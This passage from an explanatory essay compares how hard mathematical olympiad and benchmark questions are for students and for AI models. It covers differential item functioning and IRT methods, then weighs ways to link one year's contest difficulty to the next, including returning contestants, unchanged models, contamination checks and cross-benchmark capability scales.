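| 0.7 | 1.00σ | 0.77σ | 0.71σ |
| 0.9 | 1.00σ | 0.45σ | 0.44σ |

If juries chose each problem independently, the correlation for whole papers would equal the correlation for single problems, so studies of single problems give a rough idea of ρ. The assumption that difficulty varies by the same amount for students and AI also matters. If it varies twice as much for students as for AI, a full correction can't reduce the error at any value of ρ.

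### Testing a single problem

Differential item functioning means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) explains that in the uniform form, the item's difficulty shifts by the same amount at every level of ability. A problem does not show differential item functioning if models solve it less often than students only because the models are weaker at mathematics in general.

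The Mantel-Haenszel test checks whether a problem is harder for one group than for another by comparing test takers with similar total scores. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), for example, sorts AI models into three ability bands and compares groups of models within each band on the items of a safety benchmark. The invented figures below illustrate the same method for students and AI models on one olympiad problem, with two bands.

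| Total score | Students who solved it | Students who missed it | Models that solved it | Models that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower band | 60 | 240 | 1 | 19 |
| Higher band | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both bands | 140 | 260 | 21 | 39 |

Students solved the problem much more often than the models in both bands, by 20% to 5% in the lower band and 80% to 50% in the higher one. The problem looks equally hard for both groups overall, with 35% of each solving it, only because a larger share of the models are in the higher band.

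The test combines the bands into one odds ratio, α. For each band, it multiplies the students who solved the problem by the models that missed it, and divides by the number of test takers in the band. The sum of these values goes on top. The bottom uses the students who missed it and the models that solved it:

α = (60 × 19/320 + 80 × 20/140) / (240 × 1/320 + 20 × 20/140) = 14.99/3.61 ≈ 4.2

A student's odds of solving the problem are about four times those of a model with a similar total. Testers often convert this odds ratio, α, to another scale, Δ = −2.35 ln α, which gives −3.3 here. According to *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026), they usually call an effect negligible if the absolute value of Δ is below 1 and large if it is 1.5 or more. On a problem that equally able students solve half the time, a model has about a 39% chance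 if Δ is −1 and about a 19% chance if Δ is −3.3.

This method would be less reliable on a real olympiad. A system with 42 points can be matched only with students who also scored 42, and the comparison gives no information because they all solved every problem. Each problem is a sixth of the paper, so one unusual problem also shifts the total used for matching. Models that share training data or methods are not independent test takers, so 60 of them provide less evidence than 60 students.

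The test can only show that a problem is unusually hard for AI compared with the rest of the paper. If all six problems were harder for AI by the same amount, the models would appear less able.

### The olympiad evidence

Problem 1 was the easiest for people in 2025. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad, the six British students earned 41 of 42 points on it, compared with 24 on Problem 3. But when MathArena tested publicly available models, none solved Problem 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3.

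In this problem, n straight lines must cover a triangular array of points. Contestants had to find how many of the lines could be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The key observation is that when n is at least 4, one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so it is enough to examine n = 3.

Evan Chen's solution takes one sentence to reduce the problem to a smaller triangle, while Google's and OpenAI's experimental systems needed paragraphs of algebra, as Burnham pointed out for Epoch AI. He thought language models lacked the spatial intuition to see that the smaller triangle was the same problem, and guessed that the experimental systems had enough thinking time to work around this.

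A single reversal of this kind could be luck. In the Rasch model, if a solver of any ability succeeds on exactly one of two problems, the chance that it was the harder one is 1/(1 + e^g), where g is the gap in difficulty. That chance is 27% for a gap of one unit, 12% for two and 5% for three. Every public model failed on Problem 1, which is better evidence than one model's success on Problem 3. The awkward algebra in the successful proofs suggests a cause.

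The 2024 results suggest that combinatorics was especially hard for AI. Google DeepMind's systems solved Problem 6, the hardest for students, but missed Problems 3 and 5, the two combinatorics problems. If they had been equally likely to miss any two of the six problems, the chance of missing exactly those two would have been one in 15. The results are less surprising by Chen's MOHS ratings than by students' marks, since he rates Problem 6 between the two missed problems in difficulty. But Problem 5 stayed difficult for later models of a different kind. In 2025 Burnham tried it six times on the public version of Google's Deep Think, which failed every time.

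Students and AI agreed much more closely in 2026 on which problems were hard. The table compares the median contestant, the average of 36 students from six teams, and the average of the eight models that Cline's makers tested. The teams, from China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong, Australia and South Africa, finished between first and 57th in the IMO rankings and as a group were stronger than the field as a whole.

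| Average or median marks out of 7 | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median contestant | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Students from six teams | 6.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Eight AI models | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The rank correlation between the last two rows is 0.89, and a random order would match the students' order at least that well only one time in 60. Most of the agreement comes from both groups finding Problems 1, 4 and 5 easier than the other three. The two groups differed most clearly on Problem 5, where seven of the eight models got full marks while the median contestant got two points.

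Students and models with similar totals also earned their points differently. A British and an Australian student each scored 29 by solving Problem 2 and the three easier problems, and getting one point from Problems 3 and 6 together. DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro each scored 30 without solving any of the three harder problems, where each collected nine points in partial credit.

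Part of this difference may be due to marking. Cline's makers used AI graders and kept each model's best mark from several attempts at a problem, whereas IMO coordinators may be less generous with partial credit. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of earlier research on marking short answers, found that questions that people mark consistently can still be hard for AI to mark. Olympiad proofs are a different task, but the finding is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the models' partial marks.

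For the systems with perfect scores, marks don't rank the problems by difficulty. The time or number of attempts that each problem took would be more useful. In 2024, for instance, Google DeepMind's systems earned full marks on four problems, but the solving times ranged from minutes to days.

### Evidence from thousands of questions

Results from larger tests are less encouraging than those from the 2026 olympiad. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated how difficult questions are for AI by fitting a Rasch model to the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six tests. They compared these estimates with measures of difficulty that people commonly use, such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and number of reasoning steps.

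Most of the correlations with difficulty were weak. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of steps on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Neither measure was consistent across tests. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 on MATH, and answer length had a correlation of −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects.

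These figures may understate how much people and AI agree on which questions are hard, because none of the measures is based on how people did on the questions. A long answer can be easy to find, and a question for older pupils may only require a fact that younger ones haven't learned.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, avoided this problem by using questions whose difficulty had been measured by testing real students. For example, more than 300 medical students had attempted each question from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers gave the questions to 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and used a Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for AI.

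| Test | Questions | Rank correlation between human and AI difficulty | Share of all questions that over 90% of models solved | The same share among the third hardest for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

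In medicine, questions that were hard for students were almost as likely to be trivial for AI as any others. A question about an obscure fact is hard for someone who has never learned it, but the fact may appear many times in a model's training data. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI was highest in mathematics, though still below one half. Of the questions that were easiest for people, at most 1.3% on any test were ones that most models failed.

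Saturation probably lowers these correlations. When nearly all models solve three-quarters of the questions, their results show little about which of those questions are harder. The SAT data also divide questions into only three levels of difficulty. Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI may therefore agree somewhat more than the correlations indicate, but the figures do not support a full correction.

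Some studies have found much closer agreement. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites one by Liu and colleagues in which the order of difficulty based on GPT-3.5's answers had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the order for people. But the estimated difficulties were far off, with a typical error of 1.90 on questions whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. On a Brazilian school test with 1,031 questions, ten models' results made the questions look easier than they were for pupils. Such an error would cancel out in a comparison between years if it stayed the same size.

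The range of difficulty helps to explain why results vary so much. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared difficulty for AI with the five levels that people had assigned to the problems in MATH-500, a selection from MATH. The median difficulty for AI generally rose with the level, with exceptions in geometry and intermediate algebra, but difficulty for AI also varied more within the higher levels. An olympiad problem can be harder than a school exercise for both people and AI, even when the harder of two olympiad problems for people is the easier one for AI. Comparing one IMO paper with another depends on how closely difficulty for people matches difficulty for AI among olympiad problems.

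### Humanity's First Exam

The research so far used tests written for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for questions that are easy for people but that AI sometimes gets wrong. The researchers wrote short tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and kept a task only if at least one of five models made a mistake in four attempts. Four people then tried each original question with no more than pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers kept the questions that at least three of the four solved and that passed a check for ambiguity.

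The final test has 136 original questions and three close variants of each, for a total of 544. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. The human testers got 91% of the original questions right, so these models were at least as accurate as a typical person. They were less dependable across repeated attempts, with an average 86% chance of answering a question and its three variants correctly four times each.

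People and AI made mistakes on different kinds of questions. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%), where the models averaged 98%, and most accurate on visual ones (84%), where the models averaged 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and AI accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects was among the easiest for people and the hardest for models.

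A negative correlation this strong is unlikely on an ordinary exam. The researchers deliberately wrote questions that made models fail, and this selection could produce much of the correlation. A simple picture may be enough to confuse a model, but a mathematics question has to be fiddly to do so, and people also make mistakes on fiddly questions. The human figures also include questions that the researchers later removed. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and such errors matter little for olympiad problems written in words.

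A more worrying result for olympiads is that 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in a set of four spatial questions, even though reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. A detail that seems unimportant to an expert can therefore make a question much harder for most models at once.

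The amount of computing a model uses also affects which questions are hard for it. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of consistent success rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only three on visual ones. The same model can therefore have different strengths depending on how much reasoning it does, so no fixed table of AI difficulty would suit every run.

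### Many questions or six

Difficulty for people can be a useful guide to an AI's total score on a large test but misleading on an olympiad, which has only six problems. Suppose a model's true chance of solving each problem typically differs by 30 percentage points, in either direction, from the chance predicted from students' results. On an olympiad problem worth 7 points, that changes the expected score by 2.1 points. If the differences are independent, they partly cancel out over the six problems and typically change the expected total by 2.1 × √6, or about 5.1 points, which is 12% of the maximum. On a test of 600 such problems, they would typically change it by 1.2% of the maximum.

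Differences between human and AI difficulty cancel out across problems only if they are unrelated. If AI is weak at combinatorics in general, adding more combinatorics problems will not cancel out that weakness. A large test can keep the same mix of subjects every year so that the weakness affects each score equally, but an IMO paper is too short for that.

Using students' results to adjust AI scores is best justified when two papers differ greatly in difficulty or when the problems fall into clearly separate levels, as in 2026, and least justified when a single problem determines the outcome. For instance, the leading AI score rose by seven points between 2024 and 2025, which is only slightly more than the typical error calculated above.

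### Whether the gap is narrowing

At the IMO, the most visible mismatches between human and AI difficulty have shrunk. No public model solved Problem 1 in MathArena's 2025 test, but all eight models in Cline's 2026 test solved that year's Problem 1. The leading systems also earned perfect scores in 2026, so they lost no marks in any subject. As a system approaches full marks, any remaining mismatches have less effect on its score.

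*Humanity's First Exam* gives mixed evidence on whether the underlying differences are closing. Claude Fable 5.1 was consistently right on 71% of mathematical and algorithmic question sets and 31% of visual ones, and Fable 5.2 on 83% and 62%. OpenAI's figures rose from 93% and 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 98% and 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For both companies, the percentage-point gap between the two kinds of question set roughly halved.

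Odds are a fairer measure near the top of the scale, and the Mantel-Haenszel test compares them. Fable's odds of consistent success were 5.5 times as high on mathematical questions as on visual ones in the older version and 3.0 times as high in the newer one. For Astra, the ratio rose from 4.4 to 6.3. With only 40 mathematical and 51 visual question sets, these ratios are too uncertain to show a trend.

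Stronger models are not reliably better at judging what people find hard. When Li, Chen and colleagues asked models to predict difficulty for students, GPT-5's predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with the real values, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' predictions agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so several models could agree on the difficulty of an olympiad paper and still be wrong about how hard people would find it.

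## What can link one year's contest to the next

Results alone do not determine how much harder one year's contest was than another's. Putting two contests on the same scale requires a link between them, such as a test taker who sat both papers or an expert who judged both by the same standard. The IMO does not reuse problems, so the link has to come from the test takers or from outside the contest. The main candidates are returning students, national teams, expert ratings, unchanged AI models, and scales that combine many tests.

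### Students, countries and experts

Some students return for a second or third IMO. There seems to be no published figure for the share who return each year, but anyone could calculate it from the IMO's results, which list each contestant's name and marks on every problem.

Luck would matter little with enough returning students. If a contestant's total has a typical error of 5.3 points, an estimate from the 2005 marks, the difference between one student's totals in two years has an error of about 7.5 points. Averaging over 150 returning students reduces that error to 0.6 points.

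The bigger problem is that returning students have had another year of training. Suppose they have improved by four points and the new paper is two points harder. They will score two points more than the year before, and an analyst who assumes their ability hasn't changed will conclude the paper was two points easier. An AI system that scored 28 both times would then appear to have declined by two points when it had improved by two.

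Long records could remove part of this bias. If returning students have gained four points a year on average over two decades, and this year they gain only two, the new paper is probably about two points harder than the last one. This assumes that students improve at a steady rate and that papers have not become harder or easier in the long run. The method can therefore identify an unusual year but not a slow drift in difficulty.

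National teams are a weaker link because their members change. The British team's average score fell by 2.5 points between 2025 and 2026, which would suggest a slightly harder paper if the two teams were equally strong. But the team rose in the rankings, which suggests that the 2026 team was stronger. The same error of 5.3 points per student also makes the change in a six-person average uncertain by about three points, which is more than the fall itself. Averaging the same 60 countries each year would reduce the error to about 0.4 points and exclude newcomers, but if training improved everywhere, the papers would still seem easier.

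Expert ratings such as Evan Chen's can link contests from different years even if no one took both. This assumes that the expert applies the same standard every year and that a standard based on students also suits AI.

### The same model on two papers

An AI model can take this year's contest and last year's without learning anything in between, which no student can do. Suppose an old model and a new one both take two contests of 30 short-answer problems.

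| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 62% |
| New model | not tested | 81% |

The headline score rises by 31 percentage points, from 50% to 81%. The old model, unchanged, scored 12 points higher on the second paper than on the first, which accounts for that much of the rise. The other 19 points are the new model's lead over the old one on the second paper.

Percentage points are harder to gain near the top of a test, so the Rasch model expresses the improvement better. If all the problems on a paper are about equally hard, the gap between an AI's ability and the paper's difficulty is ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the share of correct answers. The three scores give gaps of 0, 0.49 and 1.45. The second paper was therefore 0.49 units easier, and the new AI model is 0.96 units stronger than the old one.

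These figures also predict that the new model would score about 72% on the first paper. If it scored 90%, it might have seen those problems in training, or the problems might suit it unusually well.

One old model is not enough for a precise link. With four attempts at each problem, the change from 50% to 62% has a standard error of up to 6.4 percentage points, so it may be due to chance. Ten old models with independent errors would reduce the standard error to about two points, though closely related models would reduce it less.

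The testing conditions also have to stay the same. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on the theory exams from both the 2025 and 2026 physics olympiads. Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.2 out of 30 on the 2025 exam and 28.0 on the 2026 exam. It was released in December 2025, so it might have seen the 2025 exam in training but could not have seen the 2026 one. Contamination would have raised the 2025 score, so the higher 2026 score suggests that the 2026 exam was easier for this model.

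But the researchers had also changed the test. Models received the 2025 problems as text only, while for 2026, those that could read images received the original pages, including diagrams. The AI grader also followed stricter rules for the 2026 paper. A change in procedure can easily shift a score by as much as Gemini 3 Flash's rose between the two years. On the 2025 paper, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.8 when it answered each problem all at once and 25.7 when it answered part by part, a difference of 2.8 points.

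### Contamination and the AIME

The main flaw in using AI models to link one year's contest to the next is that they may have trained on the older paper. This matters when last year's leading system is no longer available and a third model has to serve as the link. It does not affect a direct comparison between two models on a new paper that neither has seen.

In the example, suppose nobody can still run the system that scored 50% on the first paper, so a third model links the two papers. This model would score 50% on the first paper and 62% on the second if it had seen none of the problems, but it has seen some of the first paper's problems and scores 62% on both. The papers then look equally hard, and the new model appears to be 1.45 units stronger than the unavailable system instead of 0.96, which overstates progress by half.

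The *MathArena* project tries to avoid contamination by testing models within hours or days of a contest. It normally runs each model four times on each problem, and its leaderboard flags models released after the contest. By the time of its 2025 paper, it had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

Its researchers also looked for contamination by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They adjusted for difficulty by matching the scores that put students at the same percentile in each year. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 scores implied, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher.

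This test relies on the same assumption as other corrections based on students, so some of the excess could be because the 2024 problems suited AI. Two findings make contamination the better explanation. The excess varied widely between models that took the same two exams, which a general difference in difficulty cannot explain. It was also much smaller on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

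New contest papers can also contain problems similar to ones already online. *MathArena* found similar versions of eight problems from the 2025 AIME and one from that year's HMMT. Most of the eight were easy, and the researchers did not think they had affected the overall results.

The best anchor is a model released before both contests, but such a model may be too weak to be useful. Models from before September 2024 scored below 10% on the 2025 HMMT. If a model fails nearly every problem in both contests, its scores can't show which was harder. On the AIME, the strongest models score too high. GPT-5 scored 95% in 2025, so its score could rise only slightly if a later AIME were easier.

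### MathArena at the IMO

*MathArena* tested six public models on the 2025 IMO. Each model wrote 32 proofs of a problem and chose the best by comparing them in a knockout tournament. Each model did this four times per problem. Two human judges marked each chosen proof without knowing which model had written it.

GPT-5 averaged 16.0 points out of 42, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.3, o3 7.0, o4-mini 6.0, Grok 4 5.0 and DeepSeek-R1 2.9. One judge looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that the scores would have been below 10% without the tournament used to select proofs. Anyone who repeats the test on a later contest paper would therefore need to use the same selection method.

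The table compares the models' marks on each problem with Chen's ratings.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's rating | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Average mark of the six models | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Best model's average mark | 2.3 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0 |

The rank correlation between Chen's ratings and the problems' difficulty for the models is only about 0.5, mainly because the models did badly on Problem 1. These models could serve as anchors around the difficulty of Problems 3, 4 and 5, where they had some success. They had almost no success on Problem 2 and none on Problem 6, and they might score zero on a later version of Problem 6 whether it was much harder or slightly easier.

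Results from short-answer contests such as the AIME cannot reliably link one year's proof-writing contest to the next. Grok 4 answered 90.4% of the problems correctly across four short-answer contests, close to GPT-5's 91.3%, but earned less than a third of GPT-5's marks at the IMO. Many of Grok 4's proofs gave little more than a final answer.

Five of the six models, all but GPT-5, came out before the 2025 IMO, so they could not have trained on that paper or the next. They would have been good candidates for linking 2025 to 2026, but *MathArena* does not seem to have published results for the 2026 IMO. At its 2025 prices, running those five models four times on the new paper would have cost about $1,350, plus grading.

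The model versions would also have to match. A shared name does not guarantee this, since Epoch AI lists separate March, May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and keep a copy, but it scored lowest of the six, with 2.9 points.

*MathArena* has since switched from contests to questions based on recent research papers, because contests had become too easy for models (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). It adds questions every month and normally retires them after three months. The best model's score on the active tests rose from just under 20% for GPT-5 to 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol in about a year.

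The monthly editions offer a better check for contamination than the IMO does, because the same model can take several of them. Serious contamination should raise a model's scores on editions from before its release, but Dekoninck and colleagues report that models nearly always score about the same on earlier and later editions. A steady change in difficulty could hide such an effect. In August 2026 the project deliberately made its questions harder, so comparisons across that date need models that took editions from both before and after the change.

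### One scale from many benchmarks

A model does not have to take every test if enough other models have taken overlapping sets of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses such overlaps to put models and benchmarks on one scale. It applies the two-parameter IRT equation to average scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions. Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which takes the place of an item's discrimination.

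Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. If a model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second, the second is two units harder. Another model that took only the second and scored 50% should then score about 88% on the first. The first model links the two benchmarks because it took both.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer scores, which would provide too little overlap. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1 to fix the scale's zero point and unit.

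On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The capability scores also agreed well with a separate measure of how long a task models can complete (R² = 0.85). The method was less dependable at detecting sudden changes. It estimated that progress was nearly twice as fast from about April 2024, but in simulations with no acceleration it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

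The researchers acknowledge that one number cannot describe everything a model can do. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them yet. Many scores come from outside sources that tested models in different ways.

### Epoch's index

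Epoch AI now continuously updates a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

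Benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with ability. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on a benchmark called WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but only within a narrow range of ability.

The index allows a rough check on the IMO results. In Epoch AI's figures, the best public model scored 130.0 at the time of the 2024 IMO, 147.5 in 2025 and 162.5 in 2026. The yearly gains of 17.5 and 15.0 points look similar, but the leading IMO result made nearly all of its improvement relative to the gold cut-off in the second year.

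The index and the best IMO score track different AI systems. Google's 2024 IMO systems were specialised and much better at writing proofs than public language models, so public models catching up with them would have raised the index without raising the best IMO score much. The index is good evidence that general AI models improved in both years, but it does not show how much harder one IMO paper was than the other.

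Epoch's index also does little to link other contests across years. The closest thing to an annual contest among its benchmarks is the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. Epoch combines the 2024 and 2025 exams into one benchmark, so the index cannot estimate a separate difficulty for each.

Epoch AI also calculates a mathematics version of the index by keeping the benchmark difficulties from the general index and re-estimating each model's ability from its mathematics scores alone. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that this version cannot show long-term progress within mathematics, because Epoch scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

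Equal steps on the index may not mean equal improvements either. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a step depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. It also argues that the choice of benchmarks depends on the models being measured, so an apparent acceleration could be an artefact. *MathArena*'s replacement of contests with research questions is one example of benchmarks changing with the models. Scores from test takers who answered both the old and new questions can correct for the change, but only if both sets measure much the same ability.

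### Banks of questions with known difficulty

Another approach is to estimate the difficulty of questions in advance, then use those questions to measure new models. For *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues fitted two-parameter IRT models to the results of 102 language models. Their method gives each new model the question that should reveal most about its ability, updates the ability estimate, and chooses the next question. Strong models therefore get harder questions than weak ones.

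They tested the method on six models at various stages of training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it used a fiftieth as many questions as random selection, yet its results were steadier and better predicted how models would rank on a similar test. Across benchmarks, with ten questions from each, the new method misjudged models' ranks by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method.

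Hofmann and colleagues also tried putting all six of their benchmarks on a single scale, but separate scales worked better, which is a reason for caution about combining different contests. Their approach would be safer for several years of the same contest, if the models had not trained on the questions.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method for adding questions to a bank while keeping the same difficulty scale. Nine reference models attempt every question 40 times, and a Rasch model is used to estimate each question's difficulty. These difficulties then stay fixed, so testing a new model changes only the estimate of that model's ability. If the questions are too easy or too hard for the new model, the researchers write more and give them to the same nine reference models to place them on the existing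 scale.

The bank covers four kinds of behaviour, including following detailed instructions and refusing harmful requests, with 183 to 416 questions for each. To check its stability, Wang and colleagues left out one reference model at a time. The questions' order of difficulty hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, and the omitted model's estimated ability moved by at most 0.08 units. The estimated difficulty of some questions moved by about half a unit, so a link that relied on only a few questions would be much less reliable.

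To use this method before a contest, Olympiad organisers would have to show the problems to AI models. Researchers could use it afterwards by giving each year's paper to the same reference models. But the bank keeps a question only if at least one of the nine models passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. Problem 6 of 2025 would have failed that requirement with *MathArena*'s six models. Adding stronger models later would help with such problems, but those models might have seen the older papers.

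### The anchors compared

| Anchor | What it assumes | What breaks it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning contestants | Their improvement is zero or known | An unusual year of training, or a long-term drift in difficulty | Named results from many contests |
| A fixed group of countries | The teams are equally strong each year | Better training or a change in how countries choose teams | Team results from both years |
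| Expert ratings | The expert's standard stays the same and suits AI | Knowing the results, or problems that suit AI unusually well | Ratings of every problem |
| Unchanged AI models | The models and testing conditions are the same | Contamination, or scores near zero or the maximum | Several models' marks on both papers |
| A scale across benchmarks | One ability explains most of the scores | Specialised models or too little overlap | Many models with scores on several benchmarks |
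| A bank of calibrated questions | Question difficulties stay the same for new models | Leaked questions, or models outside the bank's range | Repeated attempts by a fixed set of models |

The best way to link AI results from neighbouring years is to test the same unchanged models on both contests, because their scores directly measure how hard each contest is for AI. Comparing AI with people still requires students' results.

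### A joint fit of people and models

Ideally, a single statistical model would include students, AI models and the problems from several olympiads. Nobody seems to have published one. The nearest attempt, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), includes both AI models and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, but it uses benchmarks rather than olympiad problems.

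A single scale did not work well there. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. The researchers therefore estimated four separate abilities, but they had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test takers and benchmarks. Repeated runs gave different answers, so the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

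Olympiad data on people are much more complete, because every contestant sits the whole paper. Data on models are becoming easier to get, and responses to 1,734 *MathArena* items are already public. The IMO still lacks results from a set of models tested on several years' papers under the same conditions.

The five older models from *MathArena*'s test could begin to link the 2025 and 2026 contests. If each model attempted each of the six new problems four times, there would be 120 proofs, or 240 sets of marks with two judges per proof. The judges would also need to re-mark some of the 2025 proofs to check that their standard had not changed.

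The statistical model would need two difficulties for each problem, one for students and one for AI. The five AI models would link the AI difficulties across the years, and returning contestants could link the student difficulties if their usual improvement were known. The two links could give different results for which paper was harder without either being wrong, because the paper that was harder for students could have been easier for AI.
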